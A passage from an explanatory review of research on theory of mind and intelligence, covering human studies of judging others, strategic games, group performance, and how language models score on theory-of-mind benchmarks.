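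The dimensions can be correlated. If suspicious people also tend to be aggressive, learning that someone is suspicious should raise one's estimate of how aggressive they are. People who know which traits go together can make better guesses about traits they have not seen. But they can still misjudge a person's position on a dimension, fail to use it, or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The same group tested the theory in four experiments, reported in *Understanding how minds vary relates to skill in inferring mental states* (2019). People who knew more about which personality traits go together scored higher on the dinner-party film (MASC). They were also better at judging the personality and intelligence of strangers after watching them recite irrelevant sentences for six to nine seconds. In the other two experiments, a character's position in mind-space changed which mental states participants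 attributed to that character.

The film is a flawed measure of accuracy because its characters are fictional and have no mental states to get right. The "correct" answer is what the script and a group of ordinary adults suggest. *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* (Long, Cuve and colleagues, 2022) used real people instead. Eight volunteers took part in mock job interviews and, halfway through and at the end, privately recorded what they were thinking. A candidate might rate his own performance from 0 to 100. Then 55 young adults watched four of the interviews, estimated each person's personality and IQ, and tried to predict what that person had reported.

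Participants who overestimated a trait also misjudged related mental states. On average, overestimating a trait by one point on a five-point scale went with overestimating a mental state by 0.89 points out of 100. This average is small partly because some effects are positive and others negative. Someone who thinks a candidate is more emotional than he is may overestimate his nervousness but underestimate his confidence. Across combinations of trait and mental state, the effect had a standard deviation of 5.7 points. To check that this variation was not random, Long and colleagues shuffled the trait labels a thousand times, and the effect varied much less in the shuffled data.

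Long and colleagues conclude that people who place others more accurately in mind-space also infer their mental states more accurately. Their results show that people use personality to infer mental states, which the theory requires, but are weaker evidence that people become more accurate by doing so. The study compared every estimate of a particular candidate's confidence with the same report from that candidate. Subtracting the same number from all the estimates doesn't change how they relate to estimates of his personality, so the slope for each combination would be much the same whatever the candidate had reported.

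The other main result is that participants who knew more about how traits go together were slightly more accurate about strangers' traits. Participants estimated, for instance, how likely it is that someone who often speaks for a group also wants people to know that they are important. Long and colleagues compared the answers with real correlations from 2,868 people. Participants who were one standard deviation better at this made errors about strangers that were about 0.05 points smaller on the five-point scale, where a typical error was around 0.8. Even this small advantage might be explained by caution. The questionnaire measures traits that are meant to be largely independent, so a participant who put every slider near the middle would probably estimate the correlations well, and the same habit would prevent large errors about strangers.

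In these studies, intelligence is mainly a trait that participants judge in other people. In Long's data, estimates of a person's IQ followed the same pattern as estimates of their personality, so misjudging how clever someone is can go with misjudging what they think. But Long and colleagues didn't measure the participants' own intelligence, so their study can't show whether intelligent people have a better mind-space.

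### Good judges of real people

In 2005, Neil Christiansen and colleagues tested students' general mental ability and what they called dispositional intelligence, which is knowledge of how traits relate to one another, to behaviour and to situations. The students then judged the personalities of job applicants on video and of people they knew. Students with higher general mental ability were more accurate, but dispositional intelligence predicted accuracy better. The two were correlated, so intelligence may improve judgment partly by making it easier to learn how people vary.

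Good judges may also draw more out of people. In a 2008 study, Tera Letzring put strangers in groups of three, let them talk, and compared their judgments of one another with a fuller picture of each person that included personality ratings by people who knew them. The better judges were more socially skilled, more agreeable and better adjusted. Letzring then asked other people to watch recordings of the conversations, and these observers were more accurate when the group contained more good judges. The observers took no part in the conversations, so they must have benefited from what the good judges got the others to reveal. Tests based on photographs or films don't measure this ability to draw people out.

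William Ickes developed a way to measure how accurately people infer each other's passing thoughts and feelings, which he called empathic accuracy. He secretly filmed two people talking while they waited for an experiment and then asked their permission to use the recording. Each of them watched it, stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote down what it was. Their partner then watched the recording, with stops at the same places, and guessed what they had written. Independent raters gave each guess 0 points if it was essentially different, 1 if it was similar and 2 if it was essentially the same.

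Strangers typically get about 20% of the possible points, and close friends and married couples about 35%. Knowing the person makes a large difference, but even spouses miss most of what the other is thinking. Ickes and his colleagues have struggled to find characteristics that reliably distinguish good perceivers from poor ones.

Apperly and colleagues object to treating accuracy as the only standard. In their view, a good interpretation is one that a group of people, including the person concerned, would agree on if they had time to discuss it. Helen is wrong by both standards, because Tom would tell her so. The standards can differ when a man denies that he is jealous but all his friends can see that he is. However, a group can agree on a flattering explanation that is false, and the proposal would count that explanation as good. What someone actually thinks matters more for predicting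 what they will do than what people would agree they think.

Their own group's test uses nine stories that young adults from varied backgrounds helped write about social situations they had experienced and cared about. Each writer decided the correct interpretation of their story. In a sample of 2,612 adolescents and adults, people did better on a story when they resembled its writer in background and in traits linked to conditions such as autism. The best performers depended least on this resemblance.

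### Would a very intelligent person misjudge ordinary people?

If resemblance helps, very intelligent people might be at a disadvantage, because few people resemble them. The argument that they will misjudge ordinary people by projecting their own reasoning has four premises:

1. People use their own mind as a starting point for predicting others.
2. A very intelligent person reasons differently from most people.
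3. They correct for this difference, but not enough.
4. The remaining error is larger than whatever they gain from being better at working things out.

Good evidence supports the first premise as it applies to knowledge. Birch and Bloom's students let what they knew affect their predictions about Vicki, and Keysar's participants did the same with the director. Conway and colleagues think we can avoid projecting by starting from the average person in our mind-space. But that average depends on whom we have met, and they suggest that a mind-space tuned to our own group may work badly for people with a different level of education. Someone who has spent thirty years among physicists could have a mistaken idea of the average person even without projecting.

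The second premise is true of hard problems almost by definition, but much less true of many everyday reactions. A brilliant person and an ordinary one who miss the same train will probably be annoyed in much the same way, so projection would do no harm. The difference between them matters when predicting, for example, whether a customer will notice the catch in a contract.

Studies of skilled people support the third premise. In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked people to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. Experts underestimated the time more than people with moderate experience did, and prompts designed to correct the bias did not help. Hinds got a similar result when she varied expertise experimentally, so expertise itself seems to cause the error. The same year, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the best performers on several tests underestimated their own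 rank. In one experiment, the top scorers on a grammar test raised their estimates of their rank after seeing other students' answers. They had apparently assumed other people found the test as easy as they did.

Neither experiment measured whether people project their own general intelligence onto others. Kruger and Dunning's top scorers also corrected themselves after seeing how other people did, which suggests that the error comes from a lack of information rather than a fixed limit.

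The fourth premise is the weakest. A simple calculation shows what it would take for it to be true. Suppose a judge's ability is J, the other person's is T, and the judge fails to correct for a fraction w of the difference. The judge's error about the other person's ability is then:

error = w × (J − T)

Someone with an IQ of 115 who leaves 40% of the difference uncorrected will overestimate an average person's IQ by 0.4 × 15, or 6 points. Someone with an IQ of 145 who leaves only 20% uncorrected will still make a larger error of 0.2 × 45, or 9 points. To match the first person's error, they would have to reduce w, the uncorrected share, to about 13%.

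Nobody has established how w changes with intelligence. The small positive correlations between intelligence and mind-reading scores count against the premise over the ordinary range, as do Christiansen's results. They provide little evidence about the extreme, because a typical sample contains very few people with an IQ of 145. If the projection argument is correct, accuracy about ordinary people should rise with intelligence up to some point and then fall.

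Long's interviews could test this argument directly, since she and her colleagues already know the IQs of the eight people in them. Researchers would need to recruit viewers with a wide range of intelligence, including many at the top, and ask them questions on which reasoning ability matters. If the argument is right, errors will grow with the gap between viewer and interviewee, and the most intelligent viewers will expect interviewees to have noticed things they in fact missed.

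## Intelligence and theory of mind in strategic games and joint work

To study how well people predict each other, economists use games in which each player's payoff depends on what the others choose. More intelligent players tend to reason more steps ahead and earn more. But a player who reasons many steps ahead can still predict the others wrongly, and lose money, by assuming they reason as far.

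### The guessing game

Everyone in a room writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If people picked numbers without thinking, the average would be about 50. Someone who expects this should choose two-thirds of 50, or 33. Someone who expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose 22, and so on.

This is level-k reasoning: choosing the best reply to opponents who, the player assumes, reason one step less. Level-0 players don't think strategically, level-1 players reply to level 0, and level-2 players reply to level 1. A level-k player in this game chooses:

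50 × (2/3)^k

The result gets closer to zero as k grows. Everyone choosing zero is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If everyone chose 30, for example, the target would be 20, and any player could win outright by choosing a number closer to 20.

Suppose that the average in one round is 35, so the target is about 23:

| Player | Choice | Distance from the target |
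|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 50 | 27 |
| Level 1 | 33 | 10 |
| Level 2 | 22 | 1 |
| Level 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Level 4 | 10 | 13 |
| Chooses the equilibrium | 0 | 23 |

The player who worked out the equilibrium analysed the game most thoroughly but did almost as badly as the one who didn't think at all. The level-2 player won with a guess of 22 because most of the others had taken about one step of reasoning. If the others had all taken five steps and chosen 7, the target would have been between 4 and 5, and 22 would have been a poor guess. Depth of reasoning, the number of steps a player takes, is therefore different from accuracy, which is how well the player's picture of the others matches what they do.

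A single choice doesn't reveal what a player believes about the others. Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024), in *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*, point out that level-k behaviour can come from a belief that others reason only a limited number of steps, or from a limit on the player's own reasoning. Someone who chooses 22 may have correctly judged how far the others would reason, or may have been unable to reason any further.

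### Do more intelligent players do better?

Burnham, Cesarini and colleagues (2009), in *Higher cognitive ability is associated with lower entries in a p-beauty contest*, found that people with higher cognitive ability chose numbers closer to the equilibrium. Economists call the guessing game a beauty contest, and *p* is the fraction of the average guess that players try to match, here two-thirds. The result is evidence about how deeply players reason, but researchers have to look at who wins to find out whether intelligent players also judge their opponents better.

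Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students a 60-question Raven's test and split each session into higher- and lower-scoring halves. They put the students into groups of three and told them which half each member came from. Each group then played ten rounds of a game in which everyone picked a number, and the number closest to 70% of the group's average won $6.

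In the last two rounds, all three players chose zero 29% of the time in groups of high scorers, compared with 15% in mixed groups and 13% in groups of low scorers. High scorers also earned more. Each group had the same total prize money, so this advantage must have come from the mixed groups, where high scorers played against people with lower scores.

Gill and Prowse also estimated that, in mixed groups, high scorers could have earned $4.61 more and low scorers $7.75 more by always reasoning at the most profitable level. In this game, players generally earned less than they could have because they reasoned too few steps.

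The high scorers reasoned further when their opponents were also high scorers, while the low scorers did not adjust. This looks more like theory of mind than calculation, since someone working only from the rules would have no reason to care who the opponents were. Gill and Prowse decided who played whom, so they can attribute the adjustment to the opponents with some confidence. But they could not vary the students' own intelligence, so part of the high scorers' success may come from something correlated with it, such as greater familiarity with mathematical puzzles.

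Among the 270 students who filled in personality questionnaires, the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones also chose lower numbers and earned more, although the effect of cognitive ability was about 75% larger. Gill and Prowse cite evidence that agreeable people have a better theory of mind, but did not test theory of mind themselves.

Gill, Knepper and colleagues came closer to separating depth from accuracy. Their 141 students played the same game for five to ten rounds, then took a matrices test and a test of judgment about how best to handle difficult situations at work. The judgment test depends partly on interpersonal skills, though it doesn't measure theory of mind directly. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.34.

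Students reasoned 1.6 levels deep on average, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the matrices test reasoned about 0.29 levels deeper. Students with better judgment also reasoned more deeply, but mainly because they tended to score higher on the matrices test.

From the fifth round on, the two abilities had opposite effects on how often students chose too low. In these rounds, 12% of choices were lower than the best reply to what the opponents actually chose. With the other ability held constant, a student one standard deviation higher on matrices was about 3 percentage points more likely to choose too low, and a student one standard deviation higher on judgment was about 3 points less likely.

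Gill and colleagues suggest this could be a curse of knowledge. Students who understand that the equilibrium is zero may overestimate how many others understand it. The projection argument in the previous section predicts this error, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers didn't ask the students what they expected others to choose, and the link with matrices scores was not statistically significant until they controlled for judgment. The more able students also earned more over the whole game, so sometimes choosing too low a number did not cancel out the benefit of reasoning further.

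### Children who ask for tokens

None of these experiments included a theory-of-mind test. *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes* (Fé, Gill and Prowse, 2022) found that theory of mind and cognitive ability both predict level-k behaviour in children. Their earlier working paper (2020) gives the details.

The researchers tested 730 children aged five to twelve at five schools in Santander, Spain. To measure theory of mind, an experimenter read stories aloud and asked what the characters believed or wanted, including what one character thought about another's thoughts. The researchers measured cognitive ability with Raven's matrices. They compared each child only with others of the same age, and the two scores correlated at 0.28, close to the usual figure for adults.

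Some weeks later the children played a game in pairs. Each child asked for between one and six tokens and received that number, plus ten more if they asked for exactly one fewer than their partner. A child who doesn't think about the partner will probably ask for six. A level-1 child expects this and asks for five, and a level-2 child expects five and asks for four. The children played five times against other pupils from their school without learning the results, so they could not copy whatever had worked. The table shows how often they made each choice and how many tokens it earned on average.

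| Tokens requested | Level | Share of choices | Average tokens earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 18% | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 19% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 19% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 17% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 13% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 14% | 2.3 |

A child who asked for five was sure of five tokens and got ten more in the 18% of cases in which the partner asked for six, which makes 6.8 on average. Reasoning a second step cost about one token, because too few partners had reasoned the first. Children who asked for four did slightly worse than those who just asked for the maximum. (Few of the children who asked for one token had probably reasoned five steps. The researchers think that many of them were choosing at random.)

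Theory of mind and cognitive ability were about equally useful. With cognitive ability held constant, a child one standard deviation above average in theory of mind was 1.7 percentage points more likely than an average child to choose five, the best choice. The equivalent figure for cognitive ability, with theory of mind held constant, was 1.9 points. Overall, 19% of children chose five, so each difference is about a tenth of that rate. The theory-of-mind effect was only marginally significant, but it was clearer when the researchers split children at the median theory-of-mind score for their age. Those above the median were 5 points more likely to choose five than those below it.

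Fe and colleagues explain why a player might need both theory of mind and cognitive ability. The player has to understand the rules, imagine a partner who asks for six, work out that five is the best reply, imagine a partner who has also worked that out, and so on. In their view, imagining the partner relies mainly on theory of mind, while understanding the rules and working out the reply rely mainly on cognitive ability, so a child who is weak at either will reason through fewer steps. This is plausible, but the experiment recorded only the children's final choices, not the steps that led to them.

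In another round, the researchers told each child whether a randomly chosen partner from the same school year had scored above or below average on Raven's. Among the older half of the children, 28% asked for four tokens when paired with a high scorer and 19% when paired with a low scorer. This adjustment made sense if they expected high scorers to ask for five. The younger half did not adjust reliably. Because partners were chosen at random, the information about them must have caused the older children's change, unless it was sampling error.

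### Reading intentions in a gift

The same children then played a gift-exchange game, in which the results for theory of mind differed from those for cognitive ability. One child, the allocator, chose between two ways of dividing ten valuable tokens with another child, the receiver. The receiver saw the division and could give one token back.

In one version of the game, the allocator could keep eight tokens or split the tokens equally. In the other, the allocator could keep only two or split them equally. An equal split gives the receiver five tokens in both versions, but it is generous only in the first, because in the second it also gives the allocator more. A receiver who wants to reward generosity should therefore give a token back more often in the first version.

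Of the receivers, 207 were offered an equal division. Overall, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to return a token when the allocator had been generous, a difference that was not quite significant. The size of this difference depended on the receiver:

| Change in the receiver | Change in the response to generosity |
|---|---|
| One year older | 5.5 points |
| Theory of mind higher by one standard deviation | 14.0 points |
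| Cognitive ability higher by one standard deviation | 0.8 points (not significant) |

Children with a better theory of mind returned tokens more selectively, according to what the allocator had given up, but they were not more generous in general. The game's rules are simple, so Fe and colleagues did not expect cognitive ability to matter much. But to recognise the allocator's generosity, a receiver has to consider an option the allocator rejected and how it must have looked to the allocator.

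This is some of the best evidence that theory of mind contributes something to behaviour that a matrices test does not measure, but it is weaker evidence that theory of mind matters more than cognitive ability. The two estimates differ by 13 points, with standard errors of 5.0 points for theory of mind and 6.1 for cognitive ability. The margin of error on that difference is at least 15 points either way, so the true effects could be the same.

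The experiment also does not show that theory of mind caused the selective giving, because the researchers varied the version of the game but not the children's abilities. The theory-of-mind test required children to follow and remember stories. Children with better language may have done better on this test and also followed the game more closely. Controlling for Raven's would not remove that advantage, because Raven's uses no words.

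Fe and colleagues also used data on thousands of English children born in the early 1990s. At age eight, the children took an IQ test and a test of recognising emotions in photographs of faces, and the two scores correlated at 0.21. Both scores predicted better social skills and more education in early adulthood after the researchers controlled for family and school background. Cognitive ability had the larger effect on education, and only cognitive ability predicted wages.

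Spending on primary schools was rising at different rates in different parts of England at the time. Fe and colleagues compared these changes with changes in test scores, and found that higher spending improved emotion recognition but not cognitive ability. If this is right, one ability can improve without the other. The comparison assumes that scores in different areas would otherwise have followed the same trend. The gain was concentrated among children from better-off families, and emotion recognition is a small part of theory of mind.

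### Two people with the same goal

Understanding other people doesn't make someone more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Fe and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gregory DeAngelo and Bryan McCannon in which adults with a better theory of mind cooperated less and earned more. When people share a goal, though, understanding each other should help them reach it.

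Markiewicz, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *It Is Not All About You*, tested this with 350 students at the University of Birmingham. They paired the participants at random, excluded pairs who turned out to be friends, and had each pair play a game over a video call with the cameras off.

One player saw four symbols, and the other saw six columns of eight symbols. Only one column contained all four. The first player had to describe the four symbols so that the partner could find that column and say in which order they appeared. The first player then clicked on them in that order. Many symbols were hard to describe or looked almost the same as another, such as two crescent moons facing opposite ways. In one exchange, a player called a symbol "waves" and then had to explain that the points went upwards, because the set also included the same waves pointing down.

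Each pair played 80 rounds and swapped roles after every ten. The time limit fell from 44 seconds to 12. A round succeeded if the player clicked all four symbols in the right order and failed if the order was wrong. Time ran out in roughly four rounds in ten, and these counted as neither. On another day, the participants took the dinner-party film test (MASC) and Raven's matrices.

Pairs failed less often when either partner had a higher film score. The two partners' scores mattered about equally (standardised coefficients of −0.17 and −0.15) and together explained 5.4% of the differences in failures between pairs. Neither partner's Raven's score predicted failures. After adjusting for Raven's, pairs in which both partners scored high on the film failed in about 10% of rounds, compared with 14% when both scored low. Mixed pairs did not differ significantly from either group.

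Film scores did not predict successes, but one partner's Raven's score did, explaining 2.7% of the differences. The partners spent equal time in each role, so it is hard to see why only one partner's intelligence would matter, and this may well be a chance result.

The results suggest that theory of mind helps people avoid misunderstandings more than it helps them finish on time. They don't rule out an effect of intelligence on misunderstandings. One partner's Raven's score had a coefficient of −0.09 for failures, about half as large as the coefficient for film scores, and a sample of 175 pairs is too small to distinguish the two reliably. Testing only students also makes any effect of intelligence harder to detect.

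Markiewicz and colleagues paired participants at random, which strengthens the finding about partners. Had participants chosen their own partners, a link between one person's theory of mind and the pair's success might have arisen because capable people choose capable partners. The study could not rule out that some participants made more effort in both the game and the film test, which they took online without supervision. Speaking clearly could also help with the game, and neither test measures it.

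### Are good groups made of intelligent people?

Larger groups might do better because their members are intelligent or because they understand one another. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues studied this question with 699 people in groups of two to five, who solved visual puzzles, brainstormed and negotiated over limited resources, among other tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, just as individuals do on intelligence tests. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, explained about 43% of the differences in the groups' performance.

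The groups' collective intelligence correlated at only 0.15 with their members' average intelligence and at 0.26 with their average score on the Eyes Test. It was also higher in groups where members took more equal turns at speaking. With only 192 groups, the gap between the two correlations is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that social skill matters more to a team than intelligence, as many readers concluded. The Eyes Test is also a doubtful measure of theory of mind.

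Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged the finding in 2017 with three studies of 312 people. In their data, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group performance. Eyes Test scores were related to IQ but had no influence on the general group factor in a model that included both. Bates and Gupta concluded that a group's intelligence simply reflects the intelligence of its members.

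Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor for groups. How members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did, and groups with higher average social perceptiveness tended to score higher.

The 2021 analysis is stronger evidence than Bates and Gupta's studies because it includes far more groups, and it makes their strongest claim, that individual intelligence explains everything, unlikely. However, it gives limited support to the idea that theory of mind makes groups intelligent. A group can divide up work well because its members understand one another, or because they are intelligent, motivated or used to working in teams. Success may also improve teamwork, since a group that is solving its problems has less to argue about.

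These studies compare groups that already differ in social perceptiveness. To show that social perceptiveness improves performance, researchers would have to train some groups in understanding others, give comparable groups unrelated training, and see whether the first groups improved more on tasks their training didn't cover.

### Working with an AI

Theory of mind may also help people work with AI. In 2025 Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann analysed data on 667 people who answered questions alone and with a language model. They separately estimated each person's ability to solve problems alone and with the AI, adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. The two abilities were distinct, so the best solo problem-solvers did not always do best with the AI.

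People who were better at taking another's perspective did better when working with the AI, but not when working alone. One possible reason is that a language model has only the information the user has given it. A user who keeps this in mind will supply the missing details, much as a player in the Birmingham game had to describe a symbol when the word "waves" was not enough for the partner to identify it.

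The result for solo work is a useful control, because if perspective-taking were only a sign of intelligence or effort, people who were good at it should also have done better alone. But Riedl and Weidmann judged perspective-taking from people's exchanges with the AI rather than from a separate test like the MASC, so someone who had learned to write good prompts could appear to have a better theory of mind.

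They also found that the AI gave a person better answers when that person showed more perspective-taking than usual. Comparing people with themselves rules out fixed differences, such as intelligence and education, as an explanation, but not causes that change from moment to moment. For example, someone who understands a particular question well will probably explain it better and also be more likely to get a good answer.

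## Whether more capable language models do better on theory-of-mind tests

Larger and newer language models usually score higher on theory-of-mind tests, and some researchers have found correlations between these scores and general capability far above the roughly 0.2 typical of adults. But the models in these comparisons differ in size, training data and training methods all at once. A model can also pass many of the tests without working out what anyone believes.

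### The dispute over false beliefs

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 40 false-belief tasks to successive language models. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, a score he compared to that of six-year-olds.

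Scores were lower in the final paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), which used stricter marking. To get credit for a task, a model had to solve all eight of its scenarios: a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. Two versions of GPT-3.5 each solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%. Requiring all eight makes the gap look large. If a model has the same chance of solving each scenario, independently of the others, 20% of tasks corresponds to about 82% of scenarios (0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20) and 75% of tasks to about 96.5%.

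Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showed how fragile the early successes were. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly continued "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the label:

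| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

With the transparent bag, the model's answer also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the text continued "She loves eating" instead, "popcorn" became the more likely word, at 58%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported "chocolate" for this prompt too, apparently because of an extra space in the story. If an extra space can change the model's answer, the model probably has no stable representation of what Sam believes.

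Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that answers a hundred easy multiplications but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers. In a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski objected that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and designed eight true-belief scenarios that one model failed. The stricter marking partly addresses Ullman's criticism, since a model that predicts a false belief in every story would fail the true-belief controls.

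The models may also have failed for reasons other than trouble reasoning about beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly, according to Keller and Eisenmann's review of the dispute in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

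In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave 757 people stories with changes like Ullman's. People failed on half of the alterations, and GPT models did badly on them too. Ullman had assumed that people would find his changes trivial.

In their main experiment, Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on five kinds of test. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs, where nearly everyone was right, and did better than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories. It did worse on social blunders. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's new curtains horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew they were new. GPT-4 usually answered that there wasn't enough information to tell. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so its low score came from caution, not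 from failing to infer what Lisa knew. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored above people on the blunders test, but further tests suggested that this was only because it tended to say that characters didn't know things.

GPT-4 still scored lower than people on the broader set of tasks in *ToMBench* (2024), averaging 75.3% compared with their 86.1%, although it did better than people on the false-belief part.

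### Newer models, harder questions

By 2026 the best models had largely mastered the familiar stories. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models on Birch and Bloom's story about Vicki's violin, varying the names, colours and objects. In every version, GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave a nearly 100% chance that Vicki would look in the container where she had put the violin. Its answers showed no curse of knowledge, unlike those of Birch and Bloom's students. The older GPT-4o gave 43% when the story did not reveal the violin's location and about 77% when it did, the reverse of the human bias.

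A model free of the bias could still be inaccurate about people. Someone who returns to find the containers rearranged might well try the one standing where hers used to be. If one person in ten would do this, 90% would be a better answer than 100%.

GPT-5 also did better than people on false-belief tasks that required planning and action in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did worse. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 again did better than people in a game of wits against a computer opponent, but earned about as much as they did in another game.

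Questions about what one person thinks another believes are harder, but many are easier than they look. In Arslan and colleagues' story, Ayla moves Murat's chocolate from the drawer to the toy box while he secretly watches, and children have to say where she thinks he will look for it. The right answer is the drawer, because Ayla doesn't know that Murat saw her move the chocolate. Children have to keep this separate from Ayla's own belief that it is in the toy box. If Murat had watched openly, Ayla would expect him to look in the toy box, and a child who simply gave Ayla's own belief would be right.

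Shanshan You, Wang and colleagues use this idea in *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) to measure how hard a question is. They start with what the first character believes, add one character at a time, and find the latest event that determines each belief in the chain. The number of different events is the question's effective order. A question that names four characters has an effective order of four only if each step depends on a different event.

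By this measure, most questions in earlier benchmarks are easier than their labels suggest. Among the hardest questions in each benchmark, 36% in ToMi, 7% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM have an effective order as high as their labelled order. For 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the correct answer matches the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow four levels of belief.

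The team's own benchmark, HopToM, published in October 2026, has 1,000 questions, all with the full effective order. The table shows how often current models were right when they answered directly.

| Model | First order | Second order | Fourth order | All five orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
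| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

People also did badly. In a small pilot with three of the stories, they answered 33% of all the questions correctly, and about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order ones. The comparison favours the models, because people could not reread the stories, whereas a model has the whole text available as it answers. Direct answers also understate the models' ability, since with extended reasoning the models averaged about 60% at the fourth order.

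### Do the scores follow general capability?

The highest published correlation comes from EQ-Bench, a test that Samuel Paech introduced in 2023. A model reads a dialogue and estimates how strongly a character feels each of several emotions. Models' scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Among people, the average correlation between recognising emotions and intelligence was 0.19.

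David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) looked for a counterpart of *g* in 591 language models. Scores on 12 tests all correlated positively and yielded a strong general factor, on which larger models tended to score higher. The tests covered reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but not theory of mind, so the study doesn't show how closely theory of mind correlates with this factor.

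In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They used 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets on pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Larger models did better on these tasks, and so did models with further training to follow instructions. Average accuracy on the two kinds of questions correlated at 0.68.

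These correlations do not show that one mechanism produces both scores. Among children aged two to twelve, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, although being taller does not teach a child words. Among models, size and amount of training may similarly raise both scores. Suppose size and training together correlate at 0.80 with theory-of-mind scores and 0.85 with pragmatics scores, and the two abilities have nothing else in common. The scores would then correlate at 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, the same as in the 48 models.

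The range of models matters too. A comparison that runs from tiny models to the best available includes much larger differences in ability than a sample of healthy adults does. If the spread in general capability shrinks to a fraction *u* of its original size, and nothing else changes, a correlation *r* becomes:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For *r* = 0.97 and *u* = 0.1, this gives 0.37. A nearly perfect correlation across all models could therefore be modest among models of similar capability, so the 0.97 is not directly comparable with the 0.19 found in people.

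The models in such samples are also related to one another. The 48 open models come from seven families, and some are versions of the same model before and after further training, so they provide less independent evidence than 48 unrelated people would.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to rule out general language ability as the common cause of models' theory-of-mind and pragmatics scores. They predicted each model's pragmatics score from its size, its type of training, and either its theory-of-mind score or its score on two tests of general language ability. The theory-of-mind score predicted pragmatics better. The two abilities therefore share more than a basic command of language. However, the analysis did not control for performance on reasoning or knowledge tests, so it can't separate theory of mind from general capability.

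Despite the high correlations, more capable models do not always score higher. In one part of *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of explicit belief modelling, Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 63% over seven categories with 8 billion parameters and 62% with 32 billion. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 88% and GPT-5 84%. On HopToM, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than Gemini 3 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line. Prompting also changes the order. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step about the prose versions of the stories, GPT-6 Sol lost the clear lead it had on direct answers, and it, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored between 58% and 60%.

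General capability thus predicts a good deal about theory-of-mind performance when models differ widely in capability, but much less when they are close. Someone choosing between two leading models can't assume that the one that scores higher in mathematics or programming will also be better at keeping track of what people believe.

### What a high score means

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) think researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind partly because they define it differently (*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people about what someone believes or wants, while others mean that it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. A machine that looks up 7 × 8 in a table gives the same answer as a person who multiplies, but gets it differently. Most of the evidence that models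 have a theory of mind concerns their answers, while most of the evidence against it comes from altered tests meant to expose a different computation, so both sides may be right.

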